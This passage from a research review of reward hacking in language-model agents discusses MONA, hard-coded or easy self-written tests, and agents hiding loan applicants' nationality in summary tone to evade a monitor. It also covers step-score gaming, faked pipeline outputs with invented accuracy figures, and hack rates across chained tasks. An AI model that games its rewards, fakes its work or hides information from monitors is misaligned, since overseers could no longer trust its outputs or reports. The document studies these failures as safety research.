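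Lindner also mentioned that agents hard-coded the answers to their tests more often under ordinary training than under MONA. This fits the distinct-danger view less well, because hard-coding is a single-step hack. He did not explain the difference. Easy tests may explain it, because they allow a shorter hard-coded solution. An agent that has written the same test ten times needs to store only one answer, while an agent with ten different tests needs a long list and incurs the length penalty. If so, some of these apparent single-step hacks were the second half of a multi-step hack that began with writing easy tests.

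The loan application environment has a different hack. The agent reads a made-up loan application and writes a summary of it without mentioning the applicant's nationality. Then, seeing only that summary, it accepts or rejects the application. A monitor, also a language model, penalises summaries that refer to nationality, even indirectly. The agent gains 1 point if its decision matches the correct label and loses 1 if it does not.

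Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that they could tell when an agent used nationality. They first labelled applicants "accept" if their income exceeded their expenses and "reject" if it did not, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Income and expenses therefore predict the label 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. An agent that ignores nationality can average at most

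$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

so a higher average means that information about nationality is getting through.

Across five seeds per method, the ordinary agents exceeded this limit and the MONA agents roughly reached it. The monitor detected almost nothing in either case, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenters then swapped the nationality in each application but kept everything else the same, including the label. The ordinary agents' reward dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' reward did not change. The swap shows that nationality caused the ordinary agents' decisions, even though their summaries never mentioned it.

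The agents hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the agent wrote that she had a very low ratio of debt to income, but when it listed her as English, the agent wrote that her income left very little to spare and that her employment history needed checking. At the second step, the agent used the tone to make its decision.

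In one run, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone, which suggests that the penalty was not what taught the agents to hide it. Farquhar and colleagues think Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, and that this tendency shaped what it tried. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study that its authors describe as incomplete, reports a similar result in a chat model with 7 billion parameters. After training on biased loan decisions, the model based its decisions entirely on attributes such as nationality or gender but rarely mentioned them in its reasoning. The study concerns what models disclose, and it gives no reason to think that a hidden bias requires a long horizon.

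Another version of the loan experiment shows that a short horizon can fail in practice. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a frozen model, one that no longer learns, which read each summary and made the loan decision. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Under MONA with this approval, the agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. M was still 1, but the approval now depended on what happened at the next step.

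### Testing whether the hack needs both steps

Ordinary training produced hacks and MONA did not, but these results don't show whether the hacks needed both steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by giving the agent's summary to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash model, which made the second-step decision in the agent's place. If the frozen model earns almost the same reward, the hack comes mostly from the summary and works with any reader, whereas a much lower reward means the hack depends on an agent that has learned to read its own summaries.

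They measure this with what they call the learned decision advantage:

$$\frac{\text{agent's reward} - \text{frozen model's reward}}{\text{agent's reward}}$$

Under ordinary training, the advantage was low at first and gradually rose. They conclude that the agent initially found a hack that needed little coordination, writing summaries of English applicants so gloomy that any reader would reject them. Later it found a better hack, becoming more skilled at recovering nationality from the summary while the frozen model did worse.

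A low advantage is weak evidence at the very start of training, because the agent and the frozen model are nearly identical. It only becomes informative once the agent scores above 0.4. A high advantage is not enough to show hacking either. The MONA agents had an advantage of about 50%, close to what the ordinary agents reached by the end, even though they did not use nationality. They wrote neutral summaries and became good at making decisions from them, which the frozen model had never learned to do.

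The advantage therefore has to be read alongside the nationality swap. The figures below are invented to illustrate the three patterns.

| Agent | Agent's reward | Frozen model's reward | Advantage | Reward falls when nationality is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks with little coordination | 0.60 | 0.55 | 8% | Yes |
| Hacks with coordination | 0.96 | 0.48 | 50% | Yes |
| Does not hack | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% | No |

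Replacing a step directly tests whether one step would have been enough for the hack, so it is the closest these experiments come to measuring multi-step hacking. Held-out tests can show that an agent hacked, and comparing horizons can show that training for later reward caused the hacking, but neither shows whether the hack needed more than one step.

The test also shows that a hack can need training for distant reward without needing two coordinated steps. The early hack needed little coordination, but the agent learned to slant its summaries only because the reward from the later decision was credited to them. Researchers who counted only coordinated hacks as evidence for the distinct-danger view would miss this one, although MONA prevented it too.

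The choice of replacement can change the result. In the triangle example, a strong frozen programmer would write a correct function and pass the ten easy tests, so the advantage would be close to zero and the hack would appear to need only the first step. A weak programmer might fail the same tests, making the second step appear necessary too. An experimenter should also replace the first step, for instance by giving the trained decision-maker a neutral summary, since a hack that needs both steps should fail when either is missing.

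### How far the results reach

The two language-model experiments compare a horizon of one step with a horizon of two, so they can't show how the hack rate changes over ten or fifty steps. The grid covers that range but has no language model in it. Both language-model experiments also use the same model. The repeated runs show that the results don't depend on the order of the data, but they give little indication of what would happen with another model or another set of problems.

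In the coding environment, the prompt told Gemini that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Farquhar and colleagues did this to give the MONA agent room to improve, because Gemini had already had so much training on similar problems that it had little left to learn. They believe the prompt subtly affected what the agent tried, but it does not seem to have created the hack, because they report that ordinary training also led to multi-step hacking without the prompt.

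A less successful experiment, reported in an appendix, had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a private limit on what it could pay. They could both profit by taking turns, with the higher-limit bidder winning each auction for a penny. The experimenters expected ordinary training over the whole series to produce this collusion, and MONA, which learned from one auction at a time, to produce normal bidding. The ordinary agents tried colluding and earned more when they did, but in the end they bid up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. Farquhar and colleagues blame the learning set-up, in which two agents were changing at once over much longer episodes. Even so, the longer horizon made a more profitable undesired strategy available, and training did not settle on it.

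Theory doesn't guarantee that hacking rises with the horizon. Even reward doesn't always rise with it, as the small decision problem with returns of 91 and −91 shows. Full optimisation over the entire episode always earns the most, but among shorter horizons, a longer one can earn less. Lindner told Filan that the team looked for assumptions that would rule out such cases and found none they were happy with. The steady increase in Camera Dropbox may therefore not hold in other environments, where an experimenter who tests only two horizons could see hacking rise, fall or stay the same.

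### Replications and later work

Heath, an independent researcher, extended the Camera Dropbox experiment. He reran the value-iteration version but took the PPO comparison from the released data instead of repeating the full training. His figures of 91.5% and 0.0% therefore confirm the results of the original runs, but they don't show that new runs would produce the same results.

Heath's own experiments test whether MONA still works when the approval comes from a trained model instead of a perfect overseer. In the most successful run with such a model, the agent never hacked, but it completed the intended task in only 11.9% of attempts. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. His runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single seed. He tried only two horizons, 1 and 4 steps, which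 are too few to trace a curve.

The trained overseer also had more information than MONA assumes. Heath built it from two classifiers, one that predicts intended behaviour and one that predicts hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. Training the second classifier requires someone to recognise hacks, but MONA's main claimed advantage is that it should work even when the overseer can't recognise them.

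Evidence from longer conversations is mixed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a chat model to maximize its score from a reward model, which rates replies in place of a human. When the chat model was trained on single replies, its score kept rising while its results on a separate evaluation, MindEval, improved and then declined. Training on whole conversations produced similar curves and some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once and offering the user a list of options.

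That overlap is closer to what the ordinary-hacks view predicts. However, training on conversations also replaced fixed conversation histories with a simulated user, so the horizon was not the only change. The shared tricks are visible in a single reply, which makes them poor evidence about hacks that take several turns. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that hacking may become more pronounced over longer horizons, but leaves multi-turn training to future work.

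Direct tests are lacking partly because developers seldom vary the horizon of language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1. Lowering γ would also confound the test. When the only reward comes at the end, a γ below 1 shrinks that reward more for longer answers and so encourages short ones. With γ at 0.99 and each token counted as a step, a correct answer of 100 tokens keeps about 37% of its reward, and one of 500 tokens keeps less than 1%. If hacking then fell, the shorter answers could be the cause. A hard limit of M steps avoids shrinking rewards inside the window, but the experimenter then needs approval or intermediate rewards to guide the earlier steps.

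*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a more selective approach that gives each kind of reward its own discount factor, γ. The models learned to exploit a reward for length, and a penalty for repetition reduced the problem. The penalty worked better with a low γ, which ties it to the repeated words. The reward for correct answers needed a high γ, because when γ was too low, performance suffered and the models quickly abandoned any line of reasoning that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. An experimenter could similarly shorten the horizon only for the reward that agents exploit, but would still have to check that the agents had not simply become worse at the task.

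## Changing episode length and the timing of reward during training

Shortening a language model's optimisation horizon is awkward, but an experimenter can change the environment instead of the training algorithm. They can delay the reward, split it into smaller pieces, or give the agent more or fewer steps. It is difficult to do this without also changing what earns reward, which could affect how often the agent hacks regardless of timing.

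### Three ways to move a reward

The simplest way to delay the reward is to add inert steps between the last action that matters and the reward. Suppose the database agent has 40 steps to write its four functions and receives a single grade at the end. In the delayed version, the environment freezes a copy of the program at step 40, then sends 60 status messages that the agent must acknowledge before it receives the grade. Without the freeze, the agent could use the extra steps to cheat by editing files or looking for the grader. The comparison group should acknowledge the same 60 messages before the task begins, so that both groups have 100-step episodes and differ only in the delay.

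A second method gives the same total reward either all at the end of the episode or in parts along the way. The grader tests one function every ten steps and awards up to a quarter of a point each time. One group is rewarded with each score immediately, and the other with the sum at step 40. That sum has to use the four recorded scores, because a later edit can break an earlier function, and regrading the finished program would then reward something different. The experimenter should also pass the scores only to the training algorithm and hide them from the agents in both groups, because an agent that reads its score at step 10 learns something about the grader.

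The third method is reward shaping. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it as $R' = R + F$, where $R$ is the original reward and $F$ is an extra reward that gives the agent feedback along the way. A careless choice of $F$ changes which behavior earns the most reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes web agents that were rewarded for individual steps and learned to fill in fields forever without submitting the form.

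Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of $F$ that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to every situation, and pays

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from situation $s$ to $s'$. They proved that this extra reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any choice of $\Phi$. They also proved that for any $F$ not of this form, there is some environment where it changes the optimal policy.

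Adding up the payments over an episode of T steps shows why the method works. Each potential gained at one step is subtracted at the next, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

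On a web form, a plain bonus of 0.1 for filling in a field would let an agent earn 5 points by filling and clearing one field 50 times, when submitting the form might earn only 1. If the potential is instead 0.1 for each field currently filled, with γ = 1, the agent gains 0.1 for filling a field and loses 0.1 for clearing it, so the loop earns nothing. At the end of the episode, the potential drops to zero and the agent loses what it collected. If the designer forgets this deduction, or a step limit ends the episode before it happens, the agent still earns reward for filling in a form it never submits.

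The theorem also applies to hacks, so if the highest-scoring policy under the original reward is a hack, it remains the highest-scoring policy after shaping. Shaping can still change how quickly training finds that policy, and which policy training ends with if it never finds it.

### How the algorithm handles a delay

Discounting shrinks the delayed reward for an honest pass and a hacked pass by the same proportion, so it doesn't favour either by itself, but it gives more relative weight to immediate rewards and penalties. With γ at 0.99, a reward delayed by 100 steps shrinks to about 37% of its value. Suppose an honest pass earns 1 point and a hacked pass earns 1.2, but the hack also incurs an immediate penalty of 0.1. If the reward for passing arrives at once, the hacked pass is worth 1.1 and the honest pass 1. If that reward arrives 100 steps later, the hacked pass is worth 0.34 and the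 honest pass 0.37.

Most training of language agents has no discount. GRPO, which gives a whole attempt the same credit, compares several attempts at one task and sets the credit for attempt $i$ to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's total reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. The formula contains no information about when the reward arrived. Zhang observes that a single wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. By the same logic, when an attempt succeeds through a multi-step hack, the first half of the hack gets full credit however many steps separate it from the reward.

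Under GRPO, none of the three methods changes the expected update. Inert steps leave $R_i$ unchanged, and instalments add up to the same $R_i$. Shaping with γ = 1 adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every attempt, but all attempts at a task start from the same state, so subtracting the mean removes it. Finding no difference in hacking across delays under GRPO would therefore be weak evidence about the agent, because the delay doesn't change the expected update.

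Delay can still add noise to training. If the agent writes the acknowledgements itself, training reinforces or discourages those tokens along with the others. They can't affect the reward, so their contributions average out to zero, but they add noise to each update. Some versions of GRPO, including the one used in *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), also divide an attempt's update by its number of tokens. Adding 1,000 inert tokens to 1,000 working ones would then halve the weight of each working token, much like lowering the learning rate. Leaving the inert tokens out of the update and the token count avoids both problems.

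Truncation, in which an agent runs out of steps, time or memory before the reward arrives, is harder to avoid, and the agent may receive no reward. *T1* describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to summarise an agent's full history failed because of a mismatched setting. The agents lost track of finished work and repeated it, their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more of them hit the time limit. Sixty status messages could cause similar problems by filling an agent's limited context.

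The same training system starts more attempts than it needs and cancels the slowest. In one measured step, it cancelled 48 of 561. If hacked attempts finish sooner, as they did in *SWE-Marathon*, cancelling the slowest would leave too many hacks and too few long honest attempts in the training data. Lengthening every episode could make this imbalance worse.

PPO can respond to delay even without a discount. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and gives an action credit when the result is better than predicted. The setting λ controls how much of this credit comes from actual rewards. A reward $k$ steps later has a direct weight of $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, and the critic's predictions supply the rest. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a reward 100 steps away has a direct weight of only 0.6%, so early actions get sensible credit only if the critic has learned to predict well.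 *T1* sets both γ and λ to 1, which credits every action with the full final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. A study of reward delay therefore needs to report λ as well as γ.

### Why hacking could rise or fall

A single reward at the end of an episode leaves the earlier steps unchecked. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) note in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* the common belief that dense rewards reduce hacking because rewarding the process gives a model fewer opportunities to cheat.

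But sparse rewards also make a long exploit harder to discover. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that if a model gives a behaviour almost no probability, it may never produce it, and training then has nothing to reinforce. The paper discusses correct solutions, but the same reasoning applies to hacks. Suppose an exploit needs four moves, and the agent makes each with a 10% chance. Only one attempt in 10,000 completes the exploit, or about one every 39 training steps at 256 attempts per step. If intermediate rewards happen to reward the individual moves, training can make each one more common separately, and the full exploit appears much sooner.

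Honest solutions to hard tasks are also difficult to find. In *T1*, a run with a pass-or-fail reward raised the base model's score on a command-line benchmark from 43.8% to 47.2%, but never reached the 49.4% of a model trained on demonstrations. When success is this rare, training reinforces whatever succeeds first, so a sparse reward might favour a short hack over a long honest solution.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that each additional shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. Even a time penalty can do this. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), agents write machine-learning scripts and lose reward for the time the scripts take. A script that crashes earns nothing, so it would lose least by crashing immediately. To remove this incentive, the experimenters penalized every failure as if it had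 used the full time limit, then subtracted another 10 points.

### Gaming the score for each step

Much of the evidence on dense rewards comes from process reward models, which judge each step of a solution, whereas outcome rewards depend only on the result. Rahman and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters against such a judge and tried several ways of turning its verdicts into a reward. One formula was

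$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where the judge marks $k$ of the $n$ steps correct, and $y$ is 1 if it accepts the whole solution and 0 if not. The model learned to break simple operations into many tiny steps. For example, a solution with three correct steps and one wrong step earns 0.30 from the first term. Splitting the three correct steps into twelve raises this to 0.37, although the error is still there.

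Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model did the opposite, putting its entire solution into one step to earn a perfect score. Both formulas used the same kind of model as the judge, so the hack depended on how the formula treated the number of steps.

Rahman and colleagues also found hacks that didn't depend on step scores. When they did not restrict the answer's format, the model appended an unrelated problem it had already solved, and the judge graded that one instead. Training rewards were perfect while accuracy on test problems was near zero. In another run, they rewarded answers that matched the majority among 16 attempts at the same problem. After about 150 training steps, the model had learned to give identical wrong answers. That reward depended only on the final answer, so a sparse reward can be just as easy to game if its scorer is weak.

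*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) kept the step scores but changed how training uses them to credit each step. The usual rule credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, while the paper's alternative uses the lowest of these scores. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.5, the first step gets 1.3 under the sum and −0.5 under the minimum. Padding with another harmless step worth 0.9 raises the sum to 2.2 but leaves the minimum at −0.5.

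When the model was trained on the sum of the step rewards, training collapsed almost at once, as the model learned to write high-scoring preliminary thinking without ever solving the problem. With the minimum step reward instead, hacking fell sharply, and the model matched the reasoning performance of training on verified answers in about 30% as many training steps. Both rules count every score up to the end of the response, so the extra hacking under the sum can't come from a longer horizon. An experimenter who compares summed step rewards with a single final reward therefore changes how much padding increases the reward as well as when the reward arrives.

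*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) studies a video-editing agent, which is closer to the tasks at issue because it uses tools over many turns. The paper compares training on the outcome reward alone with training that adds a process reward of fixed weight. With the added reward, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools and gathering evidence, but often stopped before committing to a result. It scored below the outcome-only agent on all but one type of task. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. One possible interpretation in the paper is that the agent overused behaviour that had helped earlier, and so ran out of turns.

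A designer might try to prevent this by giving step rewards only when the whole task succeeds. But *What Broke & Why* points out that every attempt fails early in training, so this rule would give no reward and bring back the problem of sparse reward. It recommends always rewarding basic structure, safety, and progress that a checker has verified, while making rewards for efficiency depend on success.

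All these experiments added a new judgement of quality, which could be wrong in new ways. None of them gave an existing reward earlier. They are good evidence that models exploit flawed step scores, but they don't show that frequent rewards themselves cause hacking.

### Partial credit for passing tests

Giving partial credit for each test passed avoids adding another judge. *T1* does this with the reward

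$$r = \frac{P}{20}$$

where $P$ is the number of checks that the finished task passes. An agent that passes 10 of 20 checks on a hard task earns 0.5, while one that passes 2 of 4 on an easy task earns 0.1. *T1* calls this a dense reward, but the density is in the number of possible values, since the reward still comes only at the end.

Under a pass-or-fail reward, an agent with no chance of finishing the task gains nothing by continuing. If each passed check earns reward, the agent has reason to take extra turns whenever it might pass one more, and *T1* does not penalize those turns. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew uncontrollably. In the main run, with a 122-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 10.4 turns to about 20.7 and levelled off after training step 60, while the score on the command-line benchmark kept improving. *T1* concludes that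 the agent was using the extra turns to pass more checks and that this was not length hacking. In a different run, which penalized length, episodes grew past 50 turns.

That conclusion is plausible for the main run, but turn counts alone can't establish it. On the final benchmark, the trained model used an average of 94.4 turns, compared with 31.5 before reinforcement learning. On six tasks that it failed, it used between 164 and 473 turns before timing out. *T1* acknowledges that these averages do not show whether the extra turns were productive. The failed summaries described earlier also increased turn counts, without any change in the reward.

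*T1* does not count hacks either. The developers removed tasks with weak checks before training, but the remaining checks ran in an environment the agent controlled and had no way to detect tampering. Its results cannot isolate the effect of partial credit, because the pass-or-fail run also differed in its tasks, starting model and training set-up.

Wong and colleagues directly compared sparse and dense rewards and counted hacks. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that runs the tests. The sparse reward gave a response full score for passing every test and nothing for passing only some. The dense reward gave a share of the full score in proportion to the tests passed. They ran each experiment with ten different random seeds.

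The models hacked slightly later under the dense reward, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the amount of hacking at the end of training was almost the same. The first hack came no later, but hacking then took longer to spread, which Wong and colleagues attribute to a smaller advantage for the first 50 hacks.

The GRPO formula shows how this can happen. Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 hacks and earns 3 points. If the other 15 earn nothing, the hack's advantage is 3.9. If partial credit instead gives five of them 0 points, five 1 point and five 2 points, the hack's advantage falls to 2.0. The hack stands out less from the group, so each update reinforces it less.

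Two runs with the dense reward also degenerated, one of them in an environment without the loophole. Their responses suddenly grew until they all hit the length limit. Wong and colleagues count such runs as hacking, so they could raise the hack rate for dense rewards even if no model overwrites a test.

This experiment comes closest to testing reward timing, but it doesn't settle the question. The model writes one response and receives one reward in both conditions, so the reward delay and the number of rewarded steps are the same. Overwriting the test function is also a single-step hack, so the experiment provides little evidence about multi-step hacking. It does show that experimenters should record when hacking becomes common, since the final rates alone would not have shown that it did so faster in one condition.

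No experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varied reward delay by itself and counted hacks has come to light, though one may exist.

### Training with different step limits

Episode length is easier to vary, and Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) have already varied it for web agents in *Thinking vs. Doing*. They trained Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model, on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. Most tasks need about six steps. Separate agents had limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps during training, and all had a limit of 30 when tested on 62 other tasks. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. They kept only the successful attempts and trained the model to imitate every action in them.

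The agent with 5 steps learned quickly, but its performance then declined, and it often stopped too early in tests, with steps left. The agent with 20 steps learned more slowly. At first it associated going back and clicking random links with success, because successful attempts also contained those actions and every action in an attempt received the same credit. The agent began to recover only after several rounds of training.

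In larger experiments, Shen and colleagues compared fixed limits of 10 and 30 steps with a limit that rose from 10 to 30 during training. They also tested on WebVoyager, which uses live websites. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 steps | 64.8% | 26.1% |

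These results show that researchers can train agents at several episode lengths, but the agents will not be equally capable afterwards. On WebVoyager, training with a fixed limit of 30 steps made the agent perform worse than it did without training. If that agent also hacked more, the reason might be that it was less able to complete tasks honestly. The limits also changed the amount of training data, since a limit of 5 steps produces fewer and shorter successful episodes.

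Counting hacks as well would take little extra work. In the larger experiments, a language model judged success during training, and it agreed with WebArena's evaluator 88.9% of the time. Some of the disagreements will be attempts that the judge passed and the evaluator would fail, and an agent could learn to produce more of them. Shen and colleagues measured success but did not report these false passes for each step limit. Running both graders on WebArena's tasks would show whether false passes become more common as the limit grows, and reading them could then separate hacks from honest mistakes.

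## Lengthening the task while the model stays the same

Experimenters who can't retrain a model can still vary the length of its tasks. They usually link short subtasks into a chain, so that each one needs the output of the one before. They then run the same model on chains of different lengths and count the hacks at each length.

Because the model's weights never change, a rise in hacking can't come from new training or from using a stronger model on the longer tasks. The design isolates how one model behaves in use, but it doesn't show what the model learned in training. A model that hacks more on long tasks may have learned to do so from delayed rewards, or it may just have more opportunities to hack. Both explanations predict that hacking will rise with task length, and they differ only in which kinds of hack should account for the rise.

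Loopholes are also easier to control in a chain of short subtasks than in a single large project. *SWE-Marathon* lists several loopholes in very long software tasks, including leftover reference files, build scripts that the agent can exploit and compilers that it can overwrite. In a chain, the experimenter already knows the loopholes in each subtask, although linking the subtasks can add others.

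### Thirteen models on chained tasks

Thaman tested 13 models this way. The agent has a command line, Python and file access, but no internet. The four task families, each with six subtasks, are building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. In the data pipeline, the agent cleans raw logs, checks them against a specification, extracts features, trains a small model, evaluates it on a hidden dataset and tests it on corrupted data. Agents attempt the subtasks separately or in chains of up to seven. A chain of seven has to repeat a subtask or include one from another family.

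The grader recomputes hashes of the earlier outputs to stop agents from skipping ahead. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes whenever the contents change. A forged file in the right format therefore fails if its contents differ from what the earlier subtask should have produced.

Agents still try to skip or fake parts of the sequence, and this makes up 31% of the hacks, more than any of the other five categories. In an example that Thaman reconstructed from recurring patterns, the agent cleans the data, skips the training, then writes an empty model file and a report with invented accuracy figures. This kind of hack needs a sequence, so agents can attempt it in a chain but not in a single subtask.

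Thaman detects hacks by applying fixed rules to a log of every command and file access. For example, the rules flag an agent that edits a protected file or reads metadata that gives away the answer. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and disagreed with the rules on three, all borderline cases in which the agent had listed a directory. The rules also flag attempts that gain no reward, so the rates include unsuccessful hacks. They can miss unfamiliar hacks too, and Thaman treats the rates as lower bounds. The categories describe the method, such as tampering or leakage, so they can't separate multi-step hacks from single-step ones.

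Overall hack rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of hacks came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient.

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining data. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. V3's hacking rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four task families. Their success rates were close, at 77.8% and 81.2%, so a large difference in competence is unlikely to explain the gap. But the two training pipelines differ in many ways, and Thaman does not claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning. The comparison is even weaker evidence about the effect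 of the optimisation horizon, which nobody varied.

Thaman also tried four protections together: restricting file access, randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step and isolating the grader more strictly. The average hack rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). This fits the ordinary-hacks view, on which the usual remedies should also work on longer tasks. But the averages combine all the tasks, so the protections may have worked less well on the longest chains.

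### The jump at length five

Hacking is rare in chains of one or two subtasks and rises moderately up to four. It climbs sharply at five, then levels off or falls slightly at six and seven. The rise is steeper for models trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth subtask being the first that agents can't check themselves. When cleaning logs, an agent can count the rows and validate the format. The grader for the fifth subtask uses hidden data, held-back log records, its own memory measurement or unseen corruptions, depending on the family. A chain of five is therefore both longer and harder to verify than a chain of four, and one can't tell from the curve which change matters.

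The task descriptions don't fully support that explanation either. In the program-speed family, the grader already uses hidden tests at the third subtask and hidden adversarial inputs at the fourth. If hidden criteria caused the jump, hacking in that family should rise at length three, but Thaman reports a jump at five in all four families. The sixth subtask also has hidden criteria, so hacking might rise again at length six, but it does not.

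A set of smaller tasks, such as validating email addresses and sorting records, provides some evidence that length matters by itself, because these tasks have no special fifth stage. Thaman reports that chains of them show the same general trend, with an average hack rate of 2.3% at length five, compared with 8.1% for the main tasks. But at rates that low, the trend is based on very few hacks.

Time pressure could be a third factor. Each run has a 15-minute limit. If a whole chain shares that limit, an agent with seven subtasks has about two minutes for each, compared with 15 minutes for a single subtask.

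To separate length from hidden criteria, an experimenter could reorder the chain so that the hidden criteria come first. In the data pipeline, the agent has to train a model before evaluating it, so the experimenter would need to supply a finished model. The agent would start by evaluating that model on hidden data and reporting which type of record the model handles worst. The agent would then clean the logs for that type, validate them, extract features and train a better model. Each subtask would still depend on the previous one's output.

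Another chain could keep the original order and give the agent a way to check its work at every stage. All three versions should allow the same time per subtask. The two explanations then predict different results.

| Chain of five subtasks | If length causes the jump | If hidden criteria cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Original order, with hidden criteria at the fifth | Jump at length 5 | Jump at length 5 |
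| Reordered, with hidden criteria at the first | Jump at length 5 | High rate from length 1 and no jump at 5 |
| Original order, with all criteria visible | Jump at length 5 | No jump |

### How many chains lie behind the curve

A single run on a leading model cost between $5 and $50, which kept the samples small. Thaman ran five chains per length for each model. If none of the five contains a hack, the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ that solves

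$$(1-p)^5 = 0.025$$

which is 52%. A model with no hacks at length four could therefore have a true rate of almost one in two. One hack in five chains moves the estimate from 0% to 20%, so the curve for any single model is mostly noise.

Pooling the models helps, but the reported pooled rate of 8.1% doesn't match any whole number of hacked chains. Thirteen models with five chains each make 65 chains, so five hacked chains would be 7.7% and six would be 9.2%. Counting each subtask separately gives 325 observations, and no whole number of those gives 8.1% either.

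Five chains per model in each of the four families would make 260 chains, and 21 hacked chains would be 8.1% of them. Each model would then have 20 chains per length, so a model with no observed hacks could still have a true hacking rate of up to 17%. This is only the simplest count that fits, since a weighted average could also give 8.1%.

The overall rates rest on more data. Thaman reports an upper limit of 1.3% for the two newest Claude models, which for a model with no hacks corresponds to about 280 observations, or 70 per family if split evenly. But one hack in 70 observations would be a rate of 1.4%, and DeepSeek-V3's rates in the four families are between 0.4% and 0.8%. The family figures may therefore be weighted too, or come from a larger set of runs. The gap between V3 and R1-Zero is large enough to be reliable despite this uncertainty, but differences of a few tenths of a percentage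 point are not.

If each model's overall rate is its chance of hacking one subtask, applying the exposure formula to each of the 13 models and averaging the results gives an expected rate of about 19% at length five, more than twice the reported 8.1%. So even after the jump, hacking may be less frequent in chains than the exposure model predicts. The comparison is rough because the overall rates could include some chains as well as single subtasks. If the shortfall is real, one possible reason is that hacks cluster, with some runs hacking several subtasks and others none.

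### Harder work with the same loopholes

Each subtask also comes in a standard and a hard version. The hard version keeps the same loopholes but has 2 to 10 times as much data, more decoys and tighter limits, so the median successful honest run takes 23 tool calls instead of 12. Comparing the two versions at a fixed chain length tests whether the amount of honest work affects hacking independently of the number of subtasks.

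All 13 models hacked more often on the hard version. Thaman concludes that agents use exploits when these are simpler than the honest solution. But the hard version also involves nearly twice as many tool calls, and so nearly twice as many chances to hack. The third column below shows the exposure model's prediction if every tool call has the same chance of a hack, so that the standard rate $H$ becomes $1-(1-H)^{23/12}$.

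| Model | Standard version | Exposure prediction for the hard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
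| o1 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.2% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.5% | 15.2% |
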